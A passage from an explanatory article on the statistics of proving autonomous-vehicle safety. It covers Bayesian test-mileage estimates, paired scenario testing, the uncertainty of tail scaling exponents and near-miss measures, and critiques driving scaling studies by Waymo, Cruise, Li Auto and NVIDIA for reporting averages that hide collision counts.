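A developer usually has some evidence of safety before road testing starts, from simulation or from checks on a backup braking system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian statistics to take this evidence into account. In one example, the engineers are 90% confident before testing that their vehicle is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They have no view about the remaining 10% of the probability, so the method assumes the worst case and places all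 of it just above the human death rate, where testing is least likely to reveal that a vehicle is unsafe.

The engineers' initial odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a safe vehicle, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of e^((h−g)n), where h is the human death rate and g is one-hundredth of it. The distance needed is

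n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) = 69 million miles,

a quarter of RAND's figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171 and the distance is 476 million miles, well above RAND's.

A single death eliminates the saving in test miles. For the same target, the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives about 1.6 billion miles with one death for the engineers with 90% confidence, compared with 435 million under the ordinary Poisson calculation. This happens because the engineers said only that the vehicle was "at least" 100 times safer. After a death, the most pessimistic reading of that claim is that they believed the vehicle was almost perfect, which the death nearly rules out.

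Even a prior meant to express ignorance can change the answer. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, gives more weight to very low rates than a flat prior does. With no deaths, it reduces the 275 million miles to about 176 million without any new evidence about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that using Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify less testing, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to build a better one from earlier evidence.

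Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much evidence carries over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new one is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million, which is more than the original vehicle needed. A scaling study tests whether the larger model is at least as safe in rare situations, so the developer can't save miles by assuming that it is.

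### Comparing two models

Simulated scenarios are much cheaper than miles, and a developer can run two models on thousands of them. If the models have failure rates p1 and p2 and each runs on its own set of independent scenarios, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

for 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 scenarios per model, and telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000. In both cases the worse model has about 47 failures and the better one about 23. The number of failures is what counts, so making failures ten times rarer makes the test ten times longer.

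Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the cost. Scenarios that both handle, or that both fail, do not help to tell them apart, so chance differences in difficulty between two test sets drop out. What remains are scenarios where only the old model fails (a share b) and scenarios where only the new one does (a share c). The number needed is about

n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

If the new model fixes half of the old failures and causes no new ones, b is 0.5%, c is zero, and about 1,600 scenarios are enough. If it fixes failures on 0.6% of scenarios but newly fails on 0.1%, the improvement is the same size, but detecting it takes about 2,200 scenarios. If the two models fail independently of each other, the formula gives 4,700 again, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of scenarios needed.

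| Failure rates | Separate scenarios for each model | Same scenarios, no new failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 16,000 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 3,900 |

Pairing helps most with small improvements, as the last row shows. It helps less when chance strongly affects the outcome, for example when simulated drivers behave differently on each run. The requirement that scenarios be independent is also hard to meet. Ten clips from the same traffic jam share most of their difficulties, so counting them as ten scenarios overstates the precision of the result.

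A developer can also combine scenario tests with road data. In the earlier example, a vehicle meets a situation every 10,000 miles, and the situation may cause at most one crash per 10 million miles, or one per 1,000 encounters. Showing this from road driving alone takes 30 million miles without such a crash. If the developer already knows how often the situation occurs, 3,000 crash-free encounters in simulation or on a test track are enough.

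But the staged encounters have to resemble the real ones, including their mix of easy and hard cases. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a tester who covers many scenarios learns little about the remaining risk without knowing how often each occurs. They cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of such faults and hardly change the failure rate.

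### The uncertainty of a tail exponent

Measuring a scaling exponent is harder than showing that one model is better than another. Suppose a developer trains one model on D examples and another on 10D, tests each on the same number of rare scenarios and counts k1 and k2 failures. If the failure rate follows a power law with no floor, ten times the data divides it by 10^b, so the estimated exponent is

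b = ln(k1/k2) / ln 10.

A Poisson count k has a standard deviation of √k, which is a fraction 1/√k of the count. That fraction is also, approximately, the standard error of ln k. The errors of two independent counts combine as squares, so

standard error of b = √(1/k1 + 1/k2) / ln 10.

Suppose aggregate loss falls with an exponent of 0.19 and the developer wants to know whether rare failures fall as fast. The small model fails 40 times and the large one 26 times. The estimated exponent for failures is also 0.19, but its standard error is 0.11. The 95% interval is therefore 0.19 ± 0.21, which is consistent with both no improvement and an exponent twice the expected one.

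Distinguishing 0.19 from a fixed value of 0.09 with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.036, which takes nearly 400 failures at the smaller data size. If the model fails in one of every 1,000 rare scenarios, the developer needs to test it on almost 400,000 rare scenarios.

Testing both models on the same scenarios would help here too. In the best case, where the large model fails only in scenarios that the small one also failed, the interval for 40 and 26 failures narrows to about ±0.10. A wider range of data sizes also improves precision, but it requires a much larger training run. With D and 100D, an exponent of 0.19 would turn 40 failures into about 17, and the interval from separate test sets would be ±0.12, even with fewer failures. Engineers can also simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweight the results.

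### Other errors in fitting the curve

The formula covers only the luck of the test scenarios. Training has its own luck, since two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points won't fail in exactly the same places. If retraining typically changes the failure rate by 20% (an assumed figure), the standard error becomes

√(1/k1 + 1/k2 + 2 × 0.2²) / ln 10.

With one training run per size, the interval could then be no narrower than ±0.24, however many scenarios the developer tested. Five runs per size would lower the limit to ±0.11, at five times the training cost.

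Two data sizes also can't show whether the curve is straight, because a straight line fits any two points. A third size may not be enough either. Suppose three models, each trained on ten times as much data as the last, have 100, 65 and 42 failures on equally large tests. A power law with an exponent of 0.19 and no floor fits these counts. So does a curve with an exponent of 0.28 that flattens towards 20 failures. The second curve predicts 62 failures for the middle model, but the random error on a count of 65 is about 8, too large to distinguish the two curves. For a model trained on a thousand times as much data as the third, the first curve predicts 11 failures and the second 23.

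Like the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents, tail and aggregate exponents are comparable only if both fits treat the irreducible term the same way.

Zero counts cause a different problem, because zero has no logarithm and so can't appear on a logarithmic plot. Leaving out the zeros removes the best results, usually those of the largest models, and makes the improvement look slower than it was. Some analysts add a small number to every count instead, but the exponent then depends on the number chosen. If failures fall from five to zero with ten times the data, adding 1 to both counts gives an exponent of 0.78, adding 0.5 gives 1.04 and adding 0.1 gives 1.71. Fitting the Poisson model to the raw counts is better, because it needs no adjustment for zeros. Even then, a drop from five to zero is weak evidence of improvement. If the two driving models were equally good, all five failures would come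 from the same one about 6% of the time.

Studies that divide the test set into scenario types face all of these problems, because each type has fewer failures than the whole set. They also make many comparisons. With 20 types and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one type will look significantly different from the average at the 5% level. A developer can apply a stricter threshold of 0.25% to each type, but then needs about 720 failures per type instead of the 380 in the earlier example. Small counts remain a problem even for a large fleet. In Waymo's comparison with human drivers, the difference in head-on crashes that set off an airbag is not statistically significant.

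How the developer chose the scenarios can also bias the result. Suppose a model trained by a certain recipe has an even chance of failing in each of 100 borderline scenes. The developer trains one such model and keeps the 50 or so scenes where it failed as the hard set. A second model trained by the same recipe would fail in only about 25 of them. If the second model were also larger, the developer might credit its size with halving the failures, even though size had no effect. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the scenes before testing either model, or by choosing them with a third model that isn't part of the comparison.

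### Near misses and hard braking

Because crashes are rare, many safety engineers instead count more frequent events, called surrogate safety measures. One is hard braking, meaning deceleration above some threshold. Another is a short time to collision (TTC), which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a TTC of two seconds.

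Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as crashes. The developer who counted 40 and 26 crashes would also have about 4,000 and 2,600 near misses, and the margin on the near-miss exponent would be ±0.02, compared with ±0.21 for crashes. But crashes may not fall at the same rate as near misses. The crash rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the share of near misses that end in a crash, so if the near-miss rate falls as D^(−b) and the share falls as D^(−c), crashes fall as D^(−(b+c)). For example, if near misses fell from 4,000 to 2,600 while the share ending in a crash rose from 1% to 1.54%, there would be 40 crashes both times. Checking whether c is zero requires crash counts, so the estimate of c would again have a wide margin.

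The share might well change between models. A cautious model may brake hard more often and crash less. A model that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so a count of hard braking would miss its worst failures.

Engineers have had the same difficulty with automatic emergency braking. To estimate how often a system brakes for no reason, they can measure how often it wrongly predicts a collision, which is more common, and multiply by the chance that a wrong prediction triggers the brakes. Betschinske and colleagues report that this could shorten testing significantly if that chance can be estimated from recordings of earlier vehicles. However, the estimate may be biased if the new system makes its wrong predictions in different circumstances, and the researchers know of no established method for correcting values taken from an older system.

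Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, argue that existing ways of predicting danger, such as time to collision (TTC), tend to either give too many false alarms or miss critical events. False alarms are hard to avoid when critical events are rare. If there are 10,000 ordinary moments for every critical one, a measure that catches every critical moment but wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones gives 100 false alarms for each real one. They propose a network that first filters out the obviously safe moments, then learns to estimate the probability of failure in the rest. It did better than older methods at landing a simulated spacecraft and keeping a two-legged robot upright, but they didn't test it on driving.

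Extreme value methods try to estimate the share of near misses that end in a crash without waiting for crashes. The analyst records the shortest TTC in each encounter, keeps those below a threshold of, say, two seconds, and fits a curve to how far below the threshold they fall. Extending the curve to a TTC of zero gives the probability of a collision. With the usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, the share of near misses that become collisions is

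(1 + 2ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where 2 is the threshold in seconds, σ is the scale of the distribution (also in seconds) and ξ describes how quickly its tail thins out.

The share of near misses that end in a collision depends heavily on ξ. With σ at 0.4 seconds, the share is 1.7% at ξ = 0.1, 0.7% as ξ approaches zero, 0.1% at ξ = −0.1 and exactly zero at ξ = −0.2. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an analyst who estimated ξ at zero couldn't rule out any of these values.

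Betschinske and colleagues give extreme value analysis their top rating for a clear mathematical basis. Their rating for its validity ranges from the lowest to the highest, and they describe all their ratings as subjective. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace road testing. Extreme value analysis relies heavily on the assumption that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. This assumption may be reasonable for a model that tends to brake slightly too late. But if a model usually keeps a safe distance and occasionally fails to detect a stopped lorry, its near misses contain little information about the crash it is most likely to have.

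## Large scaling studies scored on averages

The largest published scaling studies avoid the problem of small counts by measuring prediction error, which can be computed for every test example. With millions of examples, even a 1% difference between two models is easy to detect. The resulting curves are precise, but they are averages over mostly routine driving. The largest study, Waymo's, also plots failures in closed-loop tests, but it groups collisions with other kinds of failure.

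### Before Waymo's study

In *ML Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Yao, Ganesh and colleagues at Nuro, a self-driving company, scaled up a model that predicts how road users behave. Open-loop scores improved, but the largest models overfitted, learning the training data too closely to do well on new data.

*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024), from the robotaxi company Cruise, used far more data, training models with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on up to 120 million segments of human driving. Loss fell as D^(−0.102), in a fit without an irreducible term. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 900 times the data. An exponent this small is compatible with both Hutter's formula and Mobileye's. Larger models helped only when there was enough data. With 21 million segments or fewer, model size made almost no difference. With all 120 million,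 loss improved as models grew to 94 million parameters, then got worse.

Huang, Wolff and colleagues write that larger models trained on more varied data handle rare scenarios better. Their examples include a lane change in heavy traffic and yielding to a cyclist in the opposite lane, where a smaller model did worse. These are individual scenes, so they don't give a rate. The study's collision measure counts only planned paths that overlap stationary road users, so it excludes plans that run into a moving car. The team also balanced the training data to include many double-parked vehicles, unprotected left turns and construction zones, so recording more ordinary miles might give a different exponent.

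### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, split into 59.8 million segments of about 30 seconds. Each training example covers 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so a segment yields about nine examples. The 541 million examples are far from independent because neighbouring ones share 91% of their recording.

The 84 models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each belonged to one of seven computing budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of training), and the budgets span slightly more than a hundredfold range. Within one budget, a larger model can train on fewer examples. Very small models lack the capacity for the task and very large ones don't get enough data, so loss plotted against model size forms a U. The team fitted a parabola to each U and read off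 the best model size N, the best number of examples D and the lowest loss. As the budget C grows, the first two follow

N ∝ C^0.63 (± 0.08) and D ∝ C^0.44 (± 0.06).

With a hundred times the compute, the best model is therefore 18 times larger and trained on 7.6 times as many examples. In the formula the team used for loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, this split gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget when β is about 1.4 times α, which means that loss responds more strongly to data (D) than to model size (N). *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits*, a 2026 analysis of the fitting method, examines errors the method can produce when the two exponents differ, so Waymo's values may be somewhat off.

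The slow growth in data could limit improvement on rare scenes. In the simplest learning model, where a network needs only one example to learn a scene type, a 7.6-fold increase in data would cut the failure rate on one type from 90% to 45%. For a type a hundred times rarer, the rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.2%. On Waymo's recommended path, training on ten times as many examples of a rare scene would take about 190 times the compute, roughly the full range of compute in the study.

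Baniodeh and colleagues also found that the best driving model for a given amount of training compute is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that most of the data is uneventful driving, so a model needs many examples to learn less common behaviour. They also suggest that driving may need less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language. They didn't test either explanation.

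Waymo's formula recommends the model size that is best for average loss. At small compute budgets, the models with the lowest minADE tended to be smaller than those with the lowest loss, so the choice of measure can change the recommended size. In the language experiments by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, only the larger models learned the rare tasks, so a developer who cared mainly about rare danger might want a larger network than the formula recommends.

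### How few crashes the data contain

At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 5.6 million miles of average human driving would involve 0.07 deaths. (The earlier figure of roughly one in ten is higher because it counts a two-vehicle fatal crash twice.) A dataset would have to be 15 times as large to contain one death on average. Growing the data that much along Waymo's recommended path would take about 460 times the compute.

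Less serious crashes are also scarce. An average driver would have about 19 police-reported crashes over this distance. Because the examples overlap, each crash could appear in the future part of up to eight examples. That makes about 150 examples out of 541 million, or fewer than one in three million, and many would be near-copies of each other. Near misses would add more, but the dataset's published statistics don't include them.

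The recordings also contain other people's driving, including their mistakes. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from it by training some models only on the other road users and then measuring how well they predicted the Waymo vehicle's driving. Ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by the safety driver. This ratio was measured on average loss and could be quite different for rare scenes. Ordinary drivers probably get into trouble more often than Waymo's safety drivers do, which would make the observed miles more useful. But a model that imitates ordinary drivers may learn their mistakes as well as how they recover from them.

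### Separate curves for different road users

Waymo's headline loss mostly measures how well the model predicts other road users. The model produces 176 motion tokens per example, 22 for each of eight road users, so the Waymo vehicle's own movements account for one-eighth of the total. The headline loss could improve because the model became much better at predicting the surrounding cars, even if its predictions for the Waymo vehicle stayed the same.

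Baniodeh and colleagues therefore plotted separate curves for the Waymo vehicle, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Loss falls with compute for all four, but at different rates, and it falls faster for the Waymo vehicle than for other vehicles. They take the exponent as a sign of how hard each task is, and note that the Waymo vehicle is easier to predict because the system has exact data on that vehicle's position and movements but has to estimate everyone else's from sensor data.

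Even these broad and fairly common categories improve at different rates, so there is little reason to assume that rare scenes match the average. But the slopes can differ even when the model learns equally fast about each category, because less predictable behaviour leaves a higher floor that the loss can't fall below. Suppose one kind of road user has a floor at 20% of its starting loss and another has a floor at 60%. If the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.2 for both, a straight-line fit on log-log axes over a hundredfold increase in compute gives an exponent of 0.14 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

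These four curves also divide the test by type of road user. The cyclist curve covers both a cyclist riding steadily along a cycle lane and one swerving around an opening car door, but the first kind of scene is far more common. A better average for cyclists may therefore come almost entirely from the easy cases.

### Distance errors and extra samples

The distance errors, minADE and its probability-weighted version, also fell as compute grew. Baniodeh and colleagues write that establishing a power law for these measures would need a study over many more orders of magnitude of compute. A parabola fitted the points better, but they kept the power law as the simplest hypothesis because a parabola would probably give erratic predictions at higher compute. As with loss, the curves for distance error and closed-loop failures fit better with an irreducible term.

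They also tested having a trained model generate more possible futures, from 8 to 1,024, before choosing a few to represent them. Small models with many samples could match larger ones up to a point, beyond which improving further took less compute with a larger model.

Extra samples could help with rare events. If the model gives a 1% probability to the next car swerving, the chance that at least one sample includes the swerve is 8% with 8 samples and 47% with 64, and it is almost certain with 1,024. But the system then merges the samples into six representative paths, and a single swerve among a thousand ordinary paths may disappear at that stage. Extra samples also won't help much if the model gives the swerve almost no probability.

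One of the scores in this experiment, mean average precision (mAP), gives rare manoeuvres more weight than the headline loss does. It sorts the recorded paths into groups such as driving straight, turning left and making a U-turn, scores each group separately and then averages the scores equally, so U-turns count as much as driving straight despite having far fewer examples. mAP rose with more samples in the three models tested. This is encouraging for uncommon manoeuvres, but a U-turn is usually safe, and the average doesn't show which groups improved.

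### What the closed-loop curve counts

Waymo turned its forecasting models into drivers through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training in which each model learned to plan for the Waymo vehicle along a given route. This took 10^15 FLOPs per model, about a thousandth of the original training compute for the smallest model and a smaller fraction for the others. Baniodeh and colleagues then adjusted each model's preference for making progress until all the models drove about equally assertively. Otherwise, a more cautious model might avoid collisions just by driving less.

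The number of failed scenarios fell as compute increased, following a power law with a floor, much as the loss did. But the published curve combines collisions with the two kinds of progress failure (getting much further or much less far than the human driver), so it doesn't show how collisions alone changed.

The invented numbers below show how much the total can hide. Each row for a larger model assumes that 100 times the compute halves the total, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.15. For simplicity, each failed scenario has only one type of failure.

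| | Too much progress | Too little progress | Collisions | Total | Exponent for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 450 | 450 | 100 | 1,000 | |
| Larger model, all failures halve | 225 | 225 | 50 | 500 | 0.15 |
| Larger model, same number of collisions | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Larger model, more collisions | 175 | 175 | 150 | 500 | −0.09 |

The adjustment for assertiveness doesn't rule out any of these rows, because the two kinds of progress failure stay in the same ratio. There were 100 collisions at the start, so only a total below 100 would guarantee that collisions had fallen. At an exponent of 0.15, reaching that total takes more than four million times the compute, and a floor could keep the total from ever getting that low.

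The last row is probably the least likely. A model that predicts other road users better should hit them less often, and nothing in the study suggests that collisions increased. But the difference between the first two larger models is what matters for rare danger. Waymo had to detect collisions to compute the total, so it could presumably publish the separate counts without training another model.

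The floor is ambiguous for the same reason. Two careful drivers may leave a junction several seconds apart because one waited for a bigger gap, and by Waymo's definition the slower one might fail the scenario. Part of the floor may therefore be harmless differences in pace, but it may also include collisions that more compute won't remove.

The choice of scenarios is another limit. Baniodeh and colleagues searched their recordings for interesting and varied scenes, which should make the test harder than average driving and produce more failures to count. But these scenes aren't a sample of crashes, and without knowing how often each occurs on the road, nobody can convert the failure count into a crash rate. The team also adjusted the models' assertiveness on the same set it used for the final scores, though this probably had little effect because each model had only one setting to adjust.

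### When better predictions don't change the driving

Loss and safety could also improve at different rates because of how Waymo's simulated driver picks its plan. From 128 candidates, it chooses the plan with the smallest average distance to all the others, adjusted for progress.

Suppose something blocks the road ahead and each of the 128 plans either brakes or carries on. Without the adjustment for progress, the rule picks a braking plan only if more than half of them brake. A preference for progress raises that threshold.

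If more training raises the probability of braking from 5% to 40%, the loss on that choice falls from 3.0 to 0.92, but the vehicle still does not brake. A further rise from 45% to 55% lowers the loss only from 0.80 to 0.60, but makes the vehicle start to brake. Because the vehicle plans again every tenth of a second, it may also brake later, once the obstacle is closer and more of its plans respond to it. Whether that is soon enough depends on the speed and the distance.

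In a rare scene, closed-loop performance could therefore stay flat through large improvements in loss and then change abruptly. The average failure rate over thousands of scenes could still fall smoothly, because the scenes have different thresholds. A different selection rule, such as one that gives extra weight to any plan predicting a collision, would change the outcome even if the network and its loss stayed the same.

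### Waymo's reading of the result

Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that scaling is an important way to improve both open-loop and closed-loop performance. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, states the case more confidently. It presents the closed-loop curve as the first indication that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, and tells developers that they can begin to know "with certainty" that larger and better datasets and models will improve performance.

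The study is good evidence for the narrower conclusion. Its models differed only in scale, and all its main measures kept improving, unlike the closed-loop scores in the Li Auto study. The claim of certainty goes too far because, according to the technical report, the range of compute is too short to establish a power law for driving metrics. The closed-loop test also took place in simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the road.

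Waymo also states that generating more samples helps the model handle more challenging scenarios. The published scores for that experiment are averages over a general test set or over groups of manoeuvres, and neither kind of average isolates challenging scenes.

In their introduction, Baniodeh and colleagues ask whether larger models are "safer and more competent drivers". Their results support "more competent", in that the larger models drive more like a person in difficult simulated scenes. To judge whether they are also safer, we need to know how many collisions occurred and in which scenes.

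### Newer studies and separate collision counts

Later work supplies parts of the missing measurement, but on much smaller datasets or for models that don't drive. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) has the most convincing extrapolation. It used more than 200 training runs with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model before training it, and the actual loss was within 3.6% of the prediction. These models generate driving video, so they have no collisions of their own to count.

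They also found that repeated passes over the same recordings improved the loss about as much as new recordings would have. Repetition can help a network learn a rare dangerous scene that is already in the data, but it can't add one that nobody recorded, so this finding doesn't show that repetition can replace new recordings for such scenes.

*Senna-2* (2026) describes a driving system trained on about 10,000 hours of expert driving, and it reports collisions separately. It sets aside 256 high-risk clips for closed-loop testing and records how often the vehicle collided, how often it was at fault, and how often its time to collision stayed above one or two seconds throughout. It uses these scores to compare its method with others. Using the same measures on a series of models of increasing scale would give the collision curve that Waymo's study lacks, though 256 clips would be too few for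 a precise one. If collisions fell from 26 to 13 over a hundredfold increase in compute, the exponent would be 0.15, with a 95% margin of about ±0.14, assuming the two models ran on separate sets of clips.

Jeon and colleagues plot vehicle collisions against the amount of training data, separately from road departures. Their roughly 90,000 nine-second scenes total about 225 hours of driving, or one two-thousandth of Waymo's dataset.

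*BADAS* (2025) describes a system that watches dashcam video and warns of collisions. As its training set grew from 1,500 to 40,000 videos, its average precision, a score that rewards catching real collisions without raising false alarms, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of videos. Each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points, with no sign of a plateau. More data can evidently keep improving performance on dangerous events when a developer collects data and trains a model for that purpose. But a driving model has to avoid a collision as well as recognise that it is coming.

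## Scaling curves split by scenario, manoeuvre and outcome

Three smaller studies break their results down further than Waymo's did. Researchers at Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sorted driving into 23 scenario types, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA fitted separate curves to three manoeuvres, and Jeon and colleagues counted simulated collisions separately from road departures. Together they partly test whether rare types of driving lag behind the average and, if so, whether they have smaller exponents than common types or equal exponents but worse performance at any given scale.

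### Li Auto's 23 scenario types

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on recordings from 14 Chinese cities. It takes in images from seven cameras and data from a laser scanner, and outputs a path for the next six seconds. The full dataset has about 4 million demonstrations, or roughly 30,000 hours, and the smallest has 10,000. To make the smaller datasets, the researchers thinned out every scenario type by the same factor, so each type kept its share of the data at every size. That is a good basis for per-scenario curves, but the scaling law they published pools all 1,300 open-loop test demonstrations:

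normalised ADE = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188),

where X is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error takes about 40 times the data, and the full 400-fold range cuts it to about a third. The correlation of −0.963 makes the fit look precise, but it comes from only five models. If the scatter around the line is random, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.09 to 0.28, so halving the error could take anywhere from 11 to 2,000 times the data.

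The closed-loop test used 100 scenes, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The researchers reconstructed them in 3D so that the simulator could render what the cameras would see from a new position. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the model. The safety score makes up a quarter of the total score and combines at-fault collisions with leaving the drivable area, so even a detailed curve of the safety score would not show how collisions alone changed.

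In the first version of the paper, nearly all the closed-loop scores rise quickly up to about 2 million demonstrations and more slowly after that. The revised version, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, adds a model trained on 200,000 demonstrations and reports that gains in safety and comfort slow much earlier, between 200,000 and 700,000, while navigation and efficiency keep rising steadily. The original abstract reported a power law for performance in general, although the main text already described closed-loop results that did not fit one. The revised abstract states that closed-loop performance does not follow a power law.

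The researchers explain the slowdown by saying that small remaining differences from the human path rarely affect safety, so further gains depend on which scenes the data contain. That is plausible, but the slowdown may partly come from plotting data on a logarithmic axis and scores on a linear one. If each tenfold increase in data halves the share of failed scenes, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, failures follow an exact power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Yet a score that counts successes rises from 60 to 80, 90 and 95, so its curve flattens. Plotting failures on a logarithmic axis would show whether the slowdown is real.

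A test of 100 scenes is also too small to measure the exponent well. If ten times the data cut failures from 10 to 5, the exponent would be 0.30 ± 0.47 with each model run on a different set of scenes. Using the same scenes for both would narrow the margin, but the test would still be too small to support a denial as firm as the one in the revised abstract.

The supplement to the first version bears more directly on safety, because it breaks down how accurately the network marks out the space occupied by eight classes of object. Average overlap with the correct answer rose from 50.9% with 50,000 demonstrations to 55.5% with 700,000 and 57.8% with 2 million, mostly because of gains on things like kerbs, fences and the road surface. For movable objects, the class that presumably includes other road users, overlap rose from 57.9% to 62.3% and then fell to 58.3%, even though the average kept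 rising. The fall could be chance, since there was only one model for each amount of data.

Zheng and colleagues also tested on real roads. The model trained on 4 million demonstrations drove an average of 24.41 km between human interventions, with a separate safety module choosing among its planned paths. They give no comparable figure for the smaller models, so the road tests don't provide a scaling curve.

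### More examples of two rare types

In a separate experiment, the Li Auto team held the dataset at 2 million demonstrations and increased the number from two scenario types on which the model did poorly. The labels suggest a lane change towards a side road and a merge from a side road onto a main road. If error falls as a power of the number of examples of that type, the first and last points give the exponent. For the lane change it is

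ln(0.788/0.529) / ln(21,836/4,972) = 0.27.

| Scenario label | Examples of that type | ADE | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN_SUBROAD_LC | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 | 0.27 |
| SUBROAD_TO_MAINROAD_HIGHWAY | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 | 0.20 |

Both versions of the paper give the total improvement for the merge as 22.8%, but a fall from 0.786 to 0.593 is 24.6%. If the percentage is right and one of the error values is misprinted, the exponent is 0.19. The paper also describes the first increase in data as a doubling, although lane-change examples rose by only 45% and merge examples by 131%.

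Targeted data was very efficient. About 19,000 extra examples, replacing less than 1% of the other data, cut the error on the two types by 33% and 25%. By comparison, quadrupling the whole dataset would take 6 million more demonstrations and, at an exponent of 0.188, cut average error by 23%.

These exponents may differ from those of ordinary scaling, in which four times as many merges come with four times as much of everything else. The ordinary exponent could be larger, because the other data would also improve shared skills such as judging the speed of other cars. But it could be smaller, because ordinary scaling leaves the rare type's share of training unchanged, while the targeted experiment increases it. Under Mobileye's noise formula, quadrupling a type's share raises its signal-to-noise ratio fourfold, while quadrupling the amount of training only doubles it. It isn't clear which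 effect is larger.

The rarer type has the smaller exponent, as one would expect if rarity slowed learning. But the two types started with almost the same error, even though one had nearly eight times as many examples, so something other than frequency also affects how hard they are. The test set is also small. If its 1,300 demonstrations were spread evenly, each type would have about 57, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.20 could easily be chance.

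### Two types left out of training

The Li Auto team also removed two scenario types from training: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. They trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations of the remaining 21 types, and excluded any test scene that also belonged to one of those 21.

With 50,000 demonstrations, error was higher on the types missing from training than on similar types that the model had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the data grew, and error on the highway obstacles eventually fell below error on the similar types. The researchers conclude that the model combined skills it had learned separately, such as driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

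This contradicts the simplest learning model, in which a type with no examples never improves. It also contradicts the idea that rarer types always have smaller exponents, because a narrowing gap means that error was falling faster on the missing types, which are the rarest possible, than on the similar ones.

The result is less reassuring about safety because the researchers measured only open-loop error. Suppose a human driver moves 1.5 metres sideways for two of the six predicted seconds to avoid an obstacle. A model that matches the driver's speed but drives straight into the obstacle would have an ADE of only 0.5, lower than the 0.79 on the two difficult types above. Closed-loop tests of the same scenes would show whether the model avoids the obstacles.

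### NVIDIA's three manoeuvres

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simpler network on ten datasets, doubling in length from 16 to 8,192 hours. The network predicts the next three seconds of driving from a single front-camera image, the vehicle's current motion and a command such as "turn". The researchers tested it on recordings from different places than the training recordings, and measured the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the end of the three seconds.

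Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. For lane keeping and lane changes, the best fit was a power law with a floor. For turns, a different formula worked better:

error = β × (1/x + γ)^c,

where x is the number of hours and γ makes the curve flatten when x is large. With little data, this is close to a power law with exponent c and no floor.

| | Lane keeping | Turning | Lane changing |
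|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 91.8% | 5.2% | 3% |
| Error with 8,192 hours | 0.88 m | 1.73 m | 1.54 m |
| Exponent in the fitted formula | 0.413 | 0.110 (other formula) | 0.348 |
| Fitted floor, as a share of the highest error | 55% | 58% | 64% |
| Average slope of the fitted curve, 16 to 8,192 hours | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Improvement from the last doubling | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Judged by average slope, which treats all three curves the same way, turning improved almost as fast as lane keeping, with total reductions of about 41% and 42% respectively. Lane changing improved by only about 30%. Over the last doubling of the data, neither turning nor lane changing, the rarer manoeuvres, lagged behind lane keeping. The exponent for turning suggests much slower improvement than the one for lane keeping, but it can't be compared with the other two because it comes from a formula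 that does not subtract a floor.

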